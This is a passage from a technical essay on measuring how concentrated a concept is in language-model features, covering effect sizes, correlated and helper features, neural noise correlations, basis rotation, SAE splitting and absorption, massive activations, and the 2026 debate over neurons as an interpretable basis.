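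If both features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, subtracting 0.8 × B from A leaves the class difference at 1, because B has the same average in both classes. The variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6 and the combination has a d of 1/0.6 = 1.67. This equals D, so no other weighting gives a larger d. The AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

For any two features with correlation ρ, the formula for D can be written as

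D² = d₁² + (d₂ − ρd₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

where the last term is what the second feature adds. It is zero when d₂ = ρd₁. With d₁ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, a second feature with a "large" d of 0.8 therefore adds nothing, while one with d = 0 raises D by two thirds. Bansal and Pepe found the same U-shaped pattern for medical markers: as the second marker gets better on its own, the gain from adding it first shrinks to nothing and then grows. They argue that choosing markers by their joint performance can produce better combinations than choosing them by individual performance, but only with large samples.

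Two features can also be nearly useless separately but good together. If their effect sizes are 0.1 and −0.1 and their correlation is 0.99, each has an AUC of 0.53. Subtracting one from the other removes almost all the noise they share, which gives D = 1.41 and an AUC of 0.84. *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant* (Hamilton, 1987) gives an extreme case from regression, in which two variables almost uncorrelated with an outcome predict it perfectly together.

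Helper features make a probe's weights harder to interpret. In the formality example, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.8, so B's weight is nearly as large as A's in magnitude, but that doesn't make B a French feature.

### One strong feature among useless ones

If one feature has d = 3 and 999 others have d = 0 and are uncorrelated with it, then D = 3 and the AUC is 0.98, the same as for the hundred weak features. The best weights are zero for every feature except the strong one, although a probe trained on few texts will not find exactly those weights.

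Whether the other features are useless depends on their correlations. Suppose that 50 of them each have a correlation of 0.1 with the strong feature and none with one another. Together they account for 50 × 0.1² = 0.5 of its variance within the classes. Subtracting the part they predict doubles D² from 9 to 18 and reduces the share of texts that the best classifier gets wrong from 6.7% to 1.7%, even though every feature's d stays the same.

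### What the effect-size profile leaves open

The effect-size profile of a set of features is the list of their d values, sorted by size. The hundred features with d = 0.3 have the same profile in every row of this table, which shows how little the profile determines.

| Correlation between every pair | D | AUC of the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.98 |
| −0.005 | 4.22 | 0.999 |

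D is at least as large as the largest absolute d in the profile, because a classifier can always put all its weight on that feature. D equals this minimum when every other feature is a scaled copy of the best one plus unrelated noise. The profile sets no maximum, because with two or more features, at least one with a nonzero d, some set of correlations makes D as large as one likes. A profile published without the correlations therefore shows that the concept is at least as easy to read as the best feature suggests, but not how much easier.

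### The best pair may not contain the best features

Choosing features by their individual scores can also produce a poor set. Suppose we add one uncorrelated feature with d = 1.5 to the ten redundant features with d = 2.7. Choosing the two highest-scoring features gives D = 2.77. Pairing one of them with the new feature gives D = 3.09, which is more than all ten redundant features combined.

Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues describe an example from Pinsky and Zhu's study of ovarian cancer. Among 28 variables that could supplement CA-125, the one that improved the AUC most had an AUC of only 0.598 by itself, while others had about 0.8. It was the only one negatively correlated with CA-125. Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues' own calculations for normally distributed markers also favour negative correlations, but their simulations with strongly skewed markers showed no clear rule about which sign helps.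 SAE features are mostly zero and therefore very skewed, so the advantage of negative correlation may not hold for them.

When features are normal and uncorrelated, with the same covariance matrix in both classes, the best pair is always the two with the largest d. In 1974 Cover showed that independence alone does not guarantee this. He constructed two binary measurements, one more accurate than the other, where two independent copies of the less accurate one beat any pair that includes the more accurate one.

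On/off features provide a simple example. Feature A fires on 80% of French texts and 20% of others, so it has d = 1.5 and misclassifies 20% of texts. Feature B fires on half of French texts and never on others, so it has d = 1.41 and misclassifies 25%. If the features are independent, two like A still misclassify 20%, because a text on which only one fires is equally likely to be French or not. One A and one B misclassify 15%. Two like B misclassify only 12.5%, because any text on which either fires is French and only a quarter of French texts trigger neither.

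D ranks these pairs the wrong way round, at 2.12 for the two A features and 2.00 for the two B features. It depends only on averages and covariances, so it does not reflect that B never fires by mistake. For sparse features, D is a useful summary of linear separation but does not replace measuring error rates.

### Noise correlations in the brain

Neuroscientists have studied the same problem for decades, with neurons as the features and two stimuli as the classes. A neuron's response varies when an animal sees the same stimulus repeatedly, and noise correlations are correlations in this variation between neurons. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021) review the theory in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*. For identical neurons with equal correlations, they derive the formula Nd²/(1 + (N − 1)c) given above, which they call a signal-to-noise ratio. With d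 = 1 and c = 0.1, a typical correlation for neurons in the cortex and retina, the ratio is about 9 for 100 neurons and about 10 for 1,000. If the neurons were independent, the ratios would be 100 and 1,000.

*The Sign Rule and Beyond* (2014) summarises the view that noise correlations can improve the brain's coding, worsen it or barely matter, depending on how the noise relates to the signal. Early researchers had concluded that they harm it. Under the sign rule, a positive noise correlation helps when two neurons respond to a change of stimulus in opposite ways, and hurts when they respond in the same way. The two-feature formula gives the same result when the correlation is small. When one feature is much weaker than the other, a large positive correlation helps even if both respond in the same way, as it does with a helper feature.

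Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, measured the effect in mouse visual cortex. They recorded 273 to 386 neurons at once while the mice watched moving stripes, and calculated how well a linear decoder could distinguish two directions of motion. Their measure, a form of Fisher information that corresponds to D², grew more and more slowly as they added neurons. When they shuffled the trials of each stimulus separately for each neuron, which preserves each neuron's own statistics but destroys the correlations between neurons, information grew in proportion to the number of neurons. Their analysis included neurons with no clear response to direction, about a third of the total, because such neurons can contribute through noise correlations, as helper features do.

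Extrapolating from these recordings, Kafashan and colleagues estimated that tens of thousands of neurons, out of hundreds of thousands in that area, hold 95% of the information about direction. They describe the code as highly distributed and highly redundant. Most neurons carry some information about direction, but a decoder needs only a fraction of them to recover most of it.

Researchers disagree about whether the information eventually stops growing as neurons are added. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons from each of five mice. They also found redundancy, but no ceiling. In the mouse they describe in most detail, information grows roughly with the square root of the number of neurons. They argue that earlier studies made oversimplified assumptions about how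 noise grows with the population. A ceiling appears only if the strongest shared noise lies closely enough along the direction that separates the stimuli, and in their data it does not. Both groups agree that adding up single-neuron scores greatly overstates the information in the population, and their disagreement concerns populations larger than the ones they measured.

The shuffling control works for language models too. A researcher can shuffle each feature's values within the French texts and within the other texts, which leaves the profile unchanged, and then compare classifiers trained on the real and the shuffled data. If the shuffled data are easier to classify, the features overlap, and if they are harder, some features make others more informative.

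### Measuring how concentrated a concept is

There are several ways to put a number on how concentrated a concept is in a set of features. One is the best feature's share of D², which is its d² divided by D². Another is the top-k curve, which shows how much of D² the k features with the largest d achieve as k grows. A third uses only the profile and gives an effective number of features:

n_eff = (Σ dᵢ²)² / Σ dᵢ⁴

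This is 100 for a hundred equal values and 1 when only one value is nonzero. The three measures disagree about the four worked examples.

| Features | D | Best feature's share of D² | Features needed for 90% of D², in order of d | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with d = 0.3, uncorrelated | 3.00 | 1% | 90 | 100 |
| 10 with d = 2.7, correlation 0.9 | 2.83 | 91% | 1 | 10 |
| One with d = 1 and a helper | 1.67 | 36% | 2 | 1 |
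| One with d = 3, the rest useless | 3.00 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The effective number is the least reliable because it ignores correlations. Ten redundant features count as ten even though one would be enough, and the helper doesn't count at all. Sampling error also inflates the effective number. With 50 texts per class, one feature with d = 3 among 24,575 useless ones would give an effective number of nearly 5,000.

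The best feature's share of D² accounts for correlations, but it understates how well that feature works alone when separation is very good. If D = 10 and the best feature has d = 5, its share is only 25%, but a classifier using that feature alone misclassifies 0.6% of texts. The error rate is therefore a better scale for judging the claim that a few features suffice.

Accuracy and AUC have the opposite weakness, because they level off near their maximum. Fifty of the hundred weak features have only half of D² but already reach an AUC of 0.93. Kafashan and colleagues found that the share of correct decisions levelled off whether or not they shuffled away the correlations, so it did not show the difference they found with their information measure. A top-k curve is most informative when researchers report it on both scales.

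The top-k curve also depends on the order in which features enter. With the ten redundant features and the uncorrelated one, the ten highest-ranked features reach 78% of D², while a well-chosen pair reaches 93%. A helper with d = 0 enters last, so the curve can stay flat for thousands of features and then jump. Alternatively, one can add the feature that most improves the current combination at each step. Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues suggest a procedure of this kind, in which the researcher merges the chosen markers into one score and uses each remaining marker's correlation with that score to choose the next. This avoids adding redundant features, but it can still miss two features that are useful only as a pair.

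Another approach is to remove the correlations between features before scoring them. *Effect Size Estimation and Misclassification Rate Based Variable Selection* (2012) cites work by Zuber and Strimmer showing that this improves the ranking of the original variables. Multiplying the vector of d values by R^(−1/2) gives adjusted scores whose squares add up to D². In the formality example, A accounts for 80% of D² and the helper for 20%, although the helper's raw score was zero. However, the method splits D² equally among the ten redundant features, so each appears to supply a tenth of the separation even though any one of them could supply 91% of it alone.

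Thompson instead splits D² among the directions in which the noise varies independently. Each direction contributes the squared difference between the class averages along it, divided by the noise variance along it. Thompson suggests that Alzheimer's disease is easy to detect in brain scans because a few of these directions hold most of the signal, while the signals for depression and schizophrenia may be spread over many weak ones. In the formality example, 90% of D² comes from the direction in which A and B differ, where the noise is smallest. The effect sizes along the two noise directions are 1.58 and 0.53, compared with 1 and 0 for A and B, but D is still 1.67.

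## Does the answer depend on which features are measured?

A researcher can describe the same activations with many different sets of features, and the effect sizes depend on which set is used. A concept that appears as one strong feature in one set can appear as hundreds of weak features in another, even though the model and its activations are unchanged.

### Rotating the axes

Suppose a residual stream has 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2, and the noise within each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Suppose also that French text shifts the average by 3 along one direction u and not at all in directions perpendicular to u. If u is one of the axes, that coordinate has d = 3 and the other 767 have d = 0.

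If we rotate the axes so that u points equally along all of them, each coordinate shifts by 3/√768, or about 0.11 standard deviations, and has an AUC of 0.53. With 50 texts per class, noise alone would make the largest absolute d among the 768 coordinates about 0.65, so a search over single coordinates would not detect the shift.

| | u is an axis | u points equally along all axes |
|---|---|---|
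| Largest d | 3 | 0.11 |
| Effective number of features | 1 | 768 |
| Coordinates needed for 90% of D² | 1 | 692 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| AUC of the best probe | 0.98 | 0.98 |

D is the same in both columns because rotation cancels out of its formula. If Q is the rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ = I, the class difference becomes QΔ and the covariance matrix becomes QΣQᵀ, which gives

(QΔ)ᵀ (QΣQᵀ)⁻¹ (QΔ) = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ

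The rotation also doesn't change the predictions of a probe fitted to real data, provided training penalises only the squared length of the weight vector, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights depends on the axes because it favours directions that use few of them.

Calling a concept "concentrated" is meaningful only relative to a named basis. For any concept that a linear probe can read, some rotation turns the probe's direction into an axis, and the concept then sits in one feature. A basis is informative only if the researcher has reasons for choosing it that don't involve the concept. For example, the model's computation may treat the axes separately, as the activation function in an MLP treats neurons, or independently trained models may end up with the same axes. The basis may also allow a short description, with only a few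 features active on any input, which is what sparse autoencoders aim for.

### The raw coordinates of the stream

In real models, the coordinates of the residual stream are a slightly better choice of features than one might expect, given that the whole stream could be rotated without changing the computation. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of 12 language models on the same 627 sentences. For each coordinate of one model, they used some of the sentences to find the single coordinate of another model that correlated best with it, and measured the correlation on the rest. Then they rotated the coordinates at random and repeated the matching.

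The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The difference is small, but the original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. Rotation also weakened the match with linguistic properties such as grammaticality, and it weakened the match with brain scans of people reading the sentences by 17% in one experiment and 27% in another. But an optimised rotation did better than the original axes, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". They mention Adam as one possible cause. Adam is a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and so may favour the existing axes.

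A gap of 0.02 gives little reason to look for French in a single coordinate. Groups of coordinates do better. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, used only the sign of each coordinate. For each concept, such as animals or professions, they collected example words and scored each coordinate by how well its sign separated those words from the rest of the vocabulary. This score is the AUC of an on/off feature that is on when the coordinate is positive. They kept the coordinates that scored at least 0.75 and rated a new word by the share of those coordinates whose signs matched the concept's pattern.

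On 153 concepts in Google's Gemma 3 4B, this method reached an average AUC of 0.990 on words it had not used to choose the coordinates. The best single SAE feature for each concept averaged 0.971. The signs scored higher on 113 of the concepts, but they used a median of 41 coordinates per concept against one SAE feature. This is good evidence that these concepts can be read from raw coordinates, and it also shows them spread over dozens of coordinates. Signs along randomly rotated axes would be a useful comparison, because they too preserve much of the information in a vector.

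These tests used single words in isolation. For whole documents, Nalagatla and colleagues built a dictionary of 16,000 sign patterns and trained top-k probes on it and on an SAE of similar size, using four classification datasets. With one feature, the SAE probe was right 89.1% of the time and the sign probe 83.7%. With 50 features, both were right about 94.5% of the time. The gap at small k was widest on a language identification dataset, where two SAE features already gave almost perfect accuracy. For the same model and texts, language is therefore concentrated in a few SAE features but spread across more sign patterns. Nalagatla and colleagues attribute the difference to how they built their dictionary. Its patterns detect kinds of words, so a probe has to combine many of them to recognise a kind of document.

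### Feature splitting

An SAE's features depend on how many the researcher allows. In a larger dictionary, several features for special cases may replace one for a general concept, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied splitting using the first letters of words, which are easy to label correctly. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for words beginning with a capital "L". A probe using the top two features detected the letter clearly better than a probe using only the top one. For "N", a second feature made almost no difference.

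Suppose a small SAE has one feature that fires on every French text and on nothing else. A larger SAE splits that feature into ten, for French news, French recipes, French law and so on, each firing on a tenth of the French texts. The single feature had an AUC of 1. Each of the ten has an AUC of 0.55 and a d of 0.47, and the effective number of features rises from 1 to 10. The sum of the ten still separates French perfectly. The profile now looks like that of a distributed concept, even though French is still one direction in the stream.

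### Absorption

After feature splitting, a set of features still covers the concept. In feature absorption, the general feature remains and seems to track the concept, but it does not fire in some cases where a more specific feature does.

The sparsity penalty causes this effect. Let s and h be perpendicular unit vectors, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and h is the direction for the word "short". Since "short" starts with S, its activation vector is s + h. An SAE with one feature for each direction would rebuild this vector by activating both at strength 1, and the penalty λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ would be 2λ. If the feature for "short" instead had the direction s + h, whose length is √2, it could rebuild the vector exactly on its own with a penalty of about 1.41λ, so training favours this second solution.

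For that solution to work, the "starts with S" feature must stay off on "short". Encoder weights of s − h do this, giving 1 on another word that starts with S, whose vector is just s, and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only together with another, the general feature did not fire in those cases, and the specific feature's direction included the general one's. They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, where one feature detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81 but does not fire on "short". A second feature, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, fires instead. Its direction aligns with the "starts with S" probe about a fifth as well as the first feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a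 similar amount of that direction to the residual stream.

Researchers tested whether the model relies on the part of the "short" feature that lies along the probe's direction. They removed the feature and measured how well the model could still name the first letter. Removing it had by far the largest effect of any feature. When they first took the probe's direction out of the feature, removing the rest had no significant effect.

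Every SAE tested showed absorption, and no SAE feature matched the probe. Wider and sparser SAEs absorbed more. The best first-letter feature tended to be precise but miss many cases when the SAE activated few features per token, and to catch more cases but raise false alarms when it activated many. Which kind of feature a search by d finds therefore depends on a training setting unrelated to the concept.

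Absorption lowers the d of the general feature and scatters the missing cases across other features whose d is too small to reveal them. If "short" makes up one in a thousand of the words starting with S in a dataset, the feature that absorbs it has a d of about 0.04. A probe on the residual stream doesn't depend on how the SAE splits the direction into features, and it handles "short" like any other S word.

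### Do features settle as dictionaries grow?

There would be little point in asking whether a concept sits in one SAE feature if every increase in the SAE's size produced a new set of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that the features do stabilize. It assumes that each activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M "atoms", and proves that this list is unique in a strong sense if the atoms combine freely enough. No other list reproduces every vector exactly with fewer active features at a time, and any shorter list needs at least twice as many for some vectors. This would be a reason, independent of any particular concept, to treat one basis as the right one.

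SAEs are usually too small to hold all the atoms. Peng and colleagues prove that a small SAE trained almost as well as possible, with a suitable number of active features, recovers the most common atoms, and that larger ones recover more. This predicts that a general feature can split into specific ones as the SAE grows, then return when the SAE is larger still. For example, if there are atoms for pets, dogs and cats, an SAE with room for one feature learns roughly "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", and no feature fires on all pets. With room for three, it learns all three atoms, including "pet".

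They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in each of the five larger ones. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For one of the models, they also tracked the feature for words starting with "a". The table gives the share of inputs on which that feature fires, by the first two letters.

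| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

If the four groups were equally common and the feature never fired on other letters, its d would fall from 6.8 to 1.4 and then rise to 7.5. Its direction barely changes meanwhile, since even at 2,048 features it consists almost entirely of the "a" atom. A stable direction doesn't guarantee a stable effect size, because d depends on when the feature fires.

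When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs activate as many features at a time as the largest one, the dip in the middle disappeared. They conclude that splitting may be mainly caused by too tight a limit on active features, which fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser SAEs absorb more. The two papers disagree on whether larger SAEs help, partly because they make different assumptions. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, the general and the specific feature always have the same strength, so one can cancel the other exactly. Peng and colleagues' proof for general and specific features allows the specific one to be stronger, in which case the cancellation fails. Their SAEs also cap the number of active features and don't penalise strength, so absorbing a feature has no advantage once the cap is loose, whereas a penalty on strength favours absorption at any SAE size.

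Three further points limit what the theory can support so far. Peng and colleagues count two directions as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees between them. They studied embedding models and name residual streams as the next thing to test. Their proof applies to SAEs whose error is close to the minimum, which ordinary training may not reach. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 SAEs trained on data with 256 known features, using a much stricter threshold of 0.95. None recovered all 256, and only 0.42% of the possible matches occurred.

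### Very large activations

Some features come from a quirk of the model rather than from a concept. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These massive activations help steer the model's attention. They can be so large that a single direction accounts for most of the variance in a layer. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the share was 70% to 99.9% in a middle layer of ten models.

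An SAE has to rebuild this direction accurately to keep its error low, but it can do so in many ways. If the direction is v and the SAE needs to produce 100v, it can use one feature along v at strength 100. It can also use two features along (v + o)/√2 and (v − o)/√2, each at strength 70.7, where o is any direction perpendicular to v, because the o parts cancel. SAEs of the popular TopK type limit only the number of active features, so their training doesn't favor the single feature or any particular o. Each training run therefore ends up with a different set of features.

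If a researcher removes one of the two features, the other contributes 50v plus 50o that nothing cancels. The model performs worse, so the removed feature looks very important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose after removing each one. In the five most affected models, 44 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start. Among 50 features picked at random, 19 to 27 had no match. In the four models they checked, removing only the part of a top feature perpendicular to v caused 88% to 100% of the damage.

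One simple repair is to subtract the direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. With this change, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred. Another is to penalise strength, since the two features above need a total strength of 141 to do what one feature does with 100.

For studies that rank features by d or a similar score, the damage seems modest. Delisle and Tan trained probes on the 20 features with the highest mutual information with the label, for four tasks including film-review sentiment and news topics. The repair changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model, and individual results changed by between −2.4 and +3.1 points. This is probably because the features made to rebuild v carry little information about sentiment or topic, so they rarely rank high against such labels. Rankings by ablation are less trustworthy, though even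 there the Gemma 2 models that many SAE studies use were hardly affected.

The repair does not make the rest of the dictionary reproducible, since only 44% to 68% of all features recur from one run to another with or without it. A researcher who reports that a concept sits in one SAE feature should therefore check whether a second SAE, trained on the same activations, also has a single feature for that concept.

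### The return of the neuron

A model's own neurons do not have this problem, because using them doesn't require training a second network. Interpretability researchers largely gave up on neurons because most of them each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2026, several groups argued that giving up on them was a mistake.

The debate began in October, when Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known examples. One image model had a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's range grows step by step from one central meaning. For example, one neuron detected "iy",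 then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

His estimates come from a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Neurons in modern models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so he counts each side, or pole, separately. About 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He adds that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing.

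Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with experiments on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using the description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison because few passages activate any given neuron. Text that resembles the neuron's topic without activating it would be a harder test. In a more demanding experiment, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

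Other groups reached similar conclusions with different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the components behind a model's answers and found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for this as SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests neurons against transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what an MLP does. The paper keeps only the most active neurons and splits each by sign. These neurons matched or outperformed transcoder features in sparse probing, a top-k test, but did worse on very specific concepts, such as particular word pairs. The paper also reports that a neuron's strongest activations can be as specific to one concept as a transcoder feature's, but that the neuron responds to several things across its full range of activations.

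Cohen's d uses all of a neuron's values, including the weak ones that the model hardly needs and that fit the neuron's description worst. The same neuron can have a modest d on its raw values and a much larger one after the researcher sets weak values to zero, though strictly speaking the thresholded neuron is a different feature.

Several researchers found the claims overstated. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still mix meanings. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also doubts that knowing what a neuron mainly does can give a complete picture, because the neuron may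 do something quite different in combination with others.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who collected the reactions on his blog, objects to comparing the new 90% with a 2023 figure of 1.7%, as many readers did. The earlier figure is the approximate share of neurons in GPT-2 XL that a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret. The two figures come from different models, tools and standards. Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL and finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, Hindustan Times reports. The increase from 1.7% to 70% is very large and the model is the same, but the comparison can't show how much of the increase comes from better tools and how much from a more generous standard.

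Even if the 90% figure is right, it answers only one of the two questions about French. Each neuron may respond to few concepts, but hundreds of such neurons may share the same concept. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, bears on both questions. They examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron adds "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics that activate this neuron look unrelated, but both call for the same word.

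However, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. So a concept can be spread over many neurons that are each easy to interpret.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. They chose the neurons without labelled examples, using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and the words they promote. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

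## How can a probe on the whole stream succeed where single features fail?

A probe on the whole residual stream often detects a concept that no single feature detects well. There are three common reasons. The model may spread the concept over many weak signals. It may arrange the concept's values in a plane or around a circle, so that no single direction separates them all. Or the SAE may lose part of the information when it reconstructs the activations.

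Two experiments help tell these apart. One trains top-k probes with increasing k and compares them with the whole-space probe. The other trains a probe on the SAE's reconstruction, the vector x̂ that the decoder rebuilds from all the active features. This probe can use every active feature, so if it does worse than a probe on the original activations, the SAE has lost or distorted something the probe needs.

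| Reason | Top-k probe as k grows | Probe on the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Many weak signals | Improves slowly until it matches the whole-space probe | Matches the whole-space probe |
| Values in a plane or on a circle | Matches the whole-space probe once the k features cover the plane | Matches the whole-space probe |
| Lost information | Levels off below the whole-space probe | Falls short of it |

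Neither experiment distinguishes weak signals from a plane, which requires examining how the features vary together. A top-k probe can also fall short because it has too few training texts, so its curve alone doesn't prove that information is missing.

### Many features for one concept

Weak signals add up because the squared d values of uncorrelated features sum to D². An SAE that splits a concept into special cases also produces many weak features. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted how many features a concept needs, using a grammar that generates sentences with known labels for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The grammar let them control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occur together. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B,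 with weaker and stronger correlations between the concepts.

They then trained a probe for each concept on the SAE's features and computed how much each feature contributed. If Pⱼ is the distribution of these contributions over the features for concept j, the concept's completeness is

Cⱼ = 1 − H(Pⱼ)

where H is the entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Completeness is 1 when a single feature does all the work and 0 when all features contribute equally. A second score, disentanglement, applies the same formula to one feature's contributions across the four concepts.

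Disentanglement was high, meaning that most features mattered for no more than one concept, but completeness was low, meaning that each concept drew on many features. With most types of SAE, a top-k probe recovered most of the whole-space probe's performance with about ten features, and adding more helped little. With ReLU SAEs, the probe was still improving between 10 and 50 features. Completeness was low even when the concepts varied independently, so correlations between them did not explain the spread.

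The finding that a feature matches at most one concept is weaker than it sounds, because the grammar has only four concepts. The ten features per concept may arise because the SAE split "science" into special cases, such as words for scientists and words for findings, or because the concept itself has more than one dimension, as Mueller and colleagues suggest.

The number of features involved also varies between concepts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* measures how well individual transcoder features predict the confidence of toxicity, sentiment and reasoning probes on 100 prompts to Gemma 2 2B. For toxicity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual confidence reached 0.86. Two first-layer features, each present in about half the prompts, accounted for most of the prediction. One fires on insults to a person's intelligence and the other on expletives and slurs. For sentiment, the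 features explained at most 23% of the variation in confidence, and for reasoning at most 14%, although the two probes were right 80% and 88% of the time. The most informative sentiment feature was present in 87 prompts and fired almost equally on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects film reviews rather than opinions.

The dataset probably explains part of the toxicity result. It pairs each toxic sentence with a cleaned-up version, so the two classes differ mostly in their offensive words, which word-level features detect best. The failures on sentiment and reasoning are harder to interpret because the analysis used only the most active features and recorded whether each was present, not how strongly it fired. A concept spread over many weak features would fail this test, but so would one that depends on how strongly a feature fires or one that the transcoder only partly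 captured.

### Concepts that lie in a plane

A concept with several values need not lie along a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 represents the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century as circles, with each set in order around its own circle. The larger Mistral 7B has circles for days and months.

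Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0. Neighbouring days are 2 sin(π/7), or about 0.87, apart. A single feature captures only the projection onto one direction, which gives day k the value cos(2πk/7 − θ), where θ is the direction's angle. If θ = 0, Tuesday and Sunday get the same value. Even with the best choice of θ, the closest two days are only 0.19 apart. Noise that rarely confuses neighbouring days in the plane would therefore often confuse some of them on the line.

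For a yes-or-no question, a linear probe reads only one direction, so a single feature could also work well even if the concept lies in a plane. But the available features may not include the right direction. Suppose the twelve months lie evenly around a circle and the question is whether a month falls in the first half of the year. The direction pointing midway between March and April separates the two halves perfectly, because January to June have positive values along it and the other months have negative ones. A feature that fires only on March fires on a sixth of the positive examples and none of the negative ones, so its AUC is 0.58.

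Engels and colleagues explain why SAEs tend to learn features like the March one. Two perpendicular directions could rebuild any point in the plane, but both would have to be active on nearly every point. The sparsity penalty discourages that, so training favours many features spaced around the circle, with only a few active at a time.

They also proposed a way to tell a real plane from two separate concepts plotted together. They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a plane that holds both is reducible. A feature with a separate direction for each breed of dog is also reducible, since a dog has only one breed. A circle is irreducible because, however it is rotated, knowing one coordinate narrows down the other. For the days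 of the week in GPT-2, the two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of information under every rotation.

To search for such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features with similar decoder directions, which gave 1,000 groups for GPT-2. They then tested what each group contributes to the stream. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers could not tell why they found so few other groups with a clear meaning. There may be few such features, or many concepts may lie in more than two dimensions, which their search would miss.

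They then tested whether models compute with these circles by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They moved the model's representation of the day to another point on the circle and replaced everything else in that token's activation with its average over the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. A plane built only from a group of SAE features worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, moving the day within this plane put the new answer ahead of the original by 2.0 logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens), compared with 2.6 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. So the SAE had captured the days of the week in a group of features rather than in a single one.

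### Information the SAE discards

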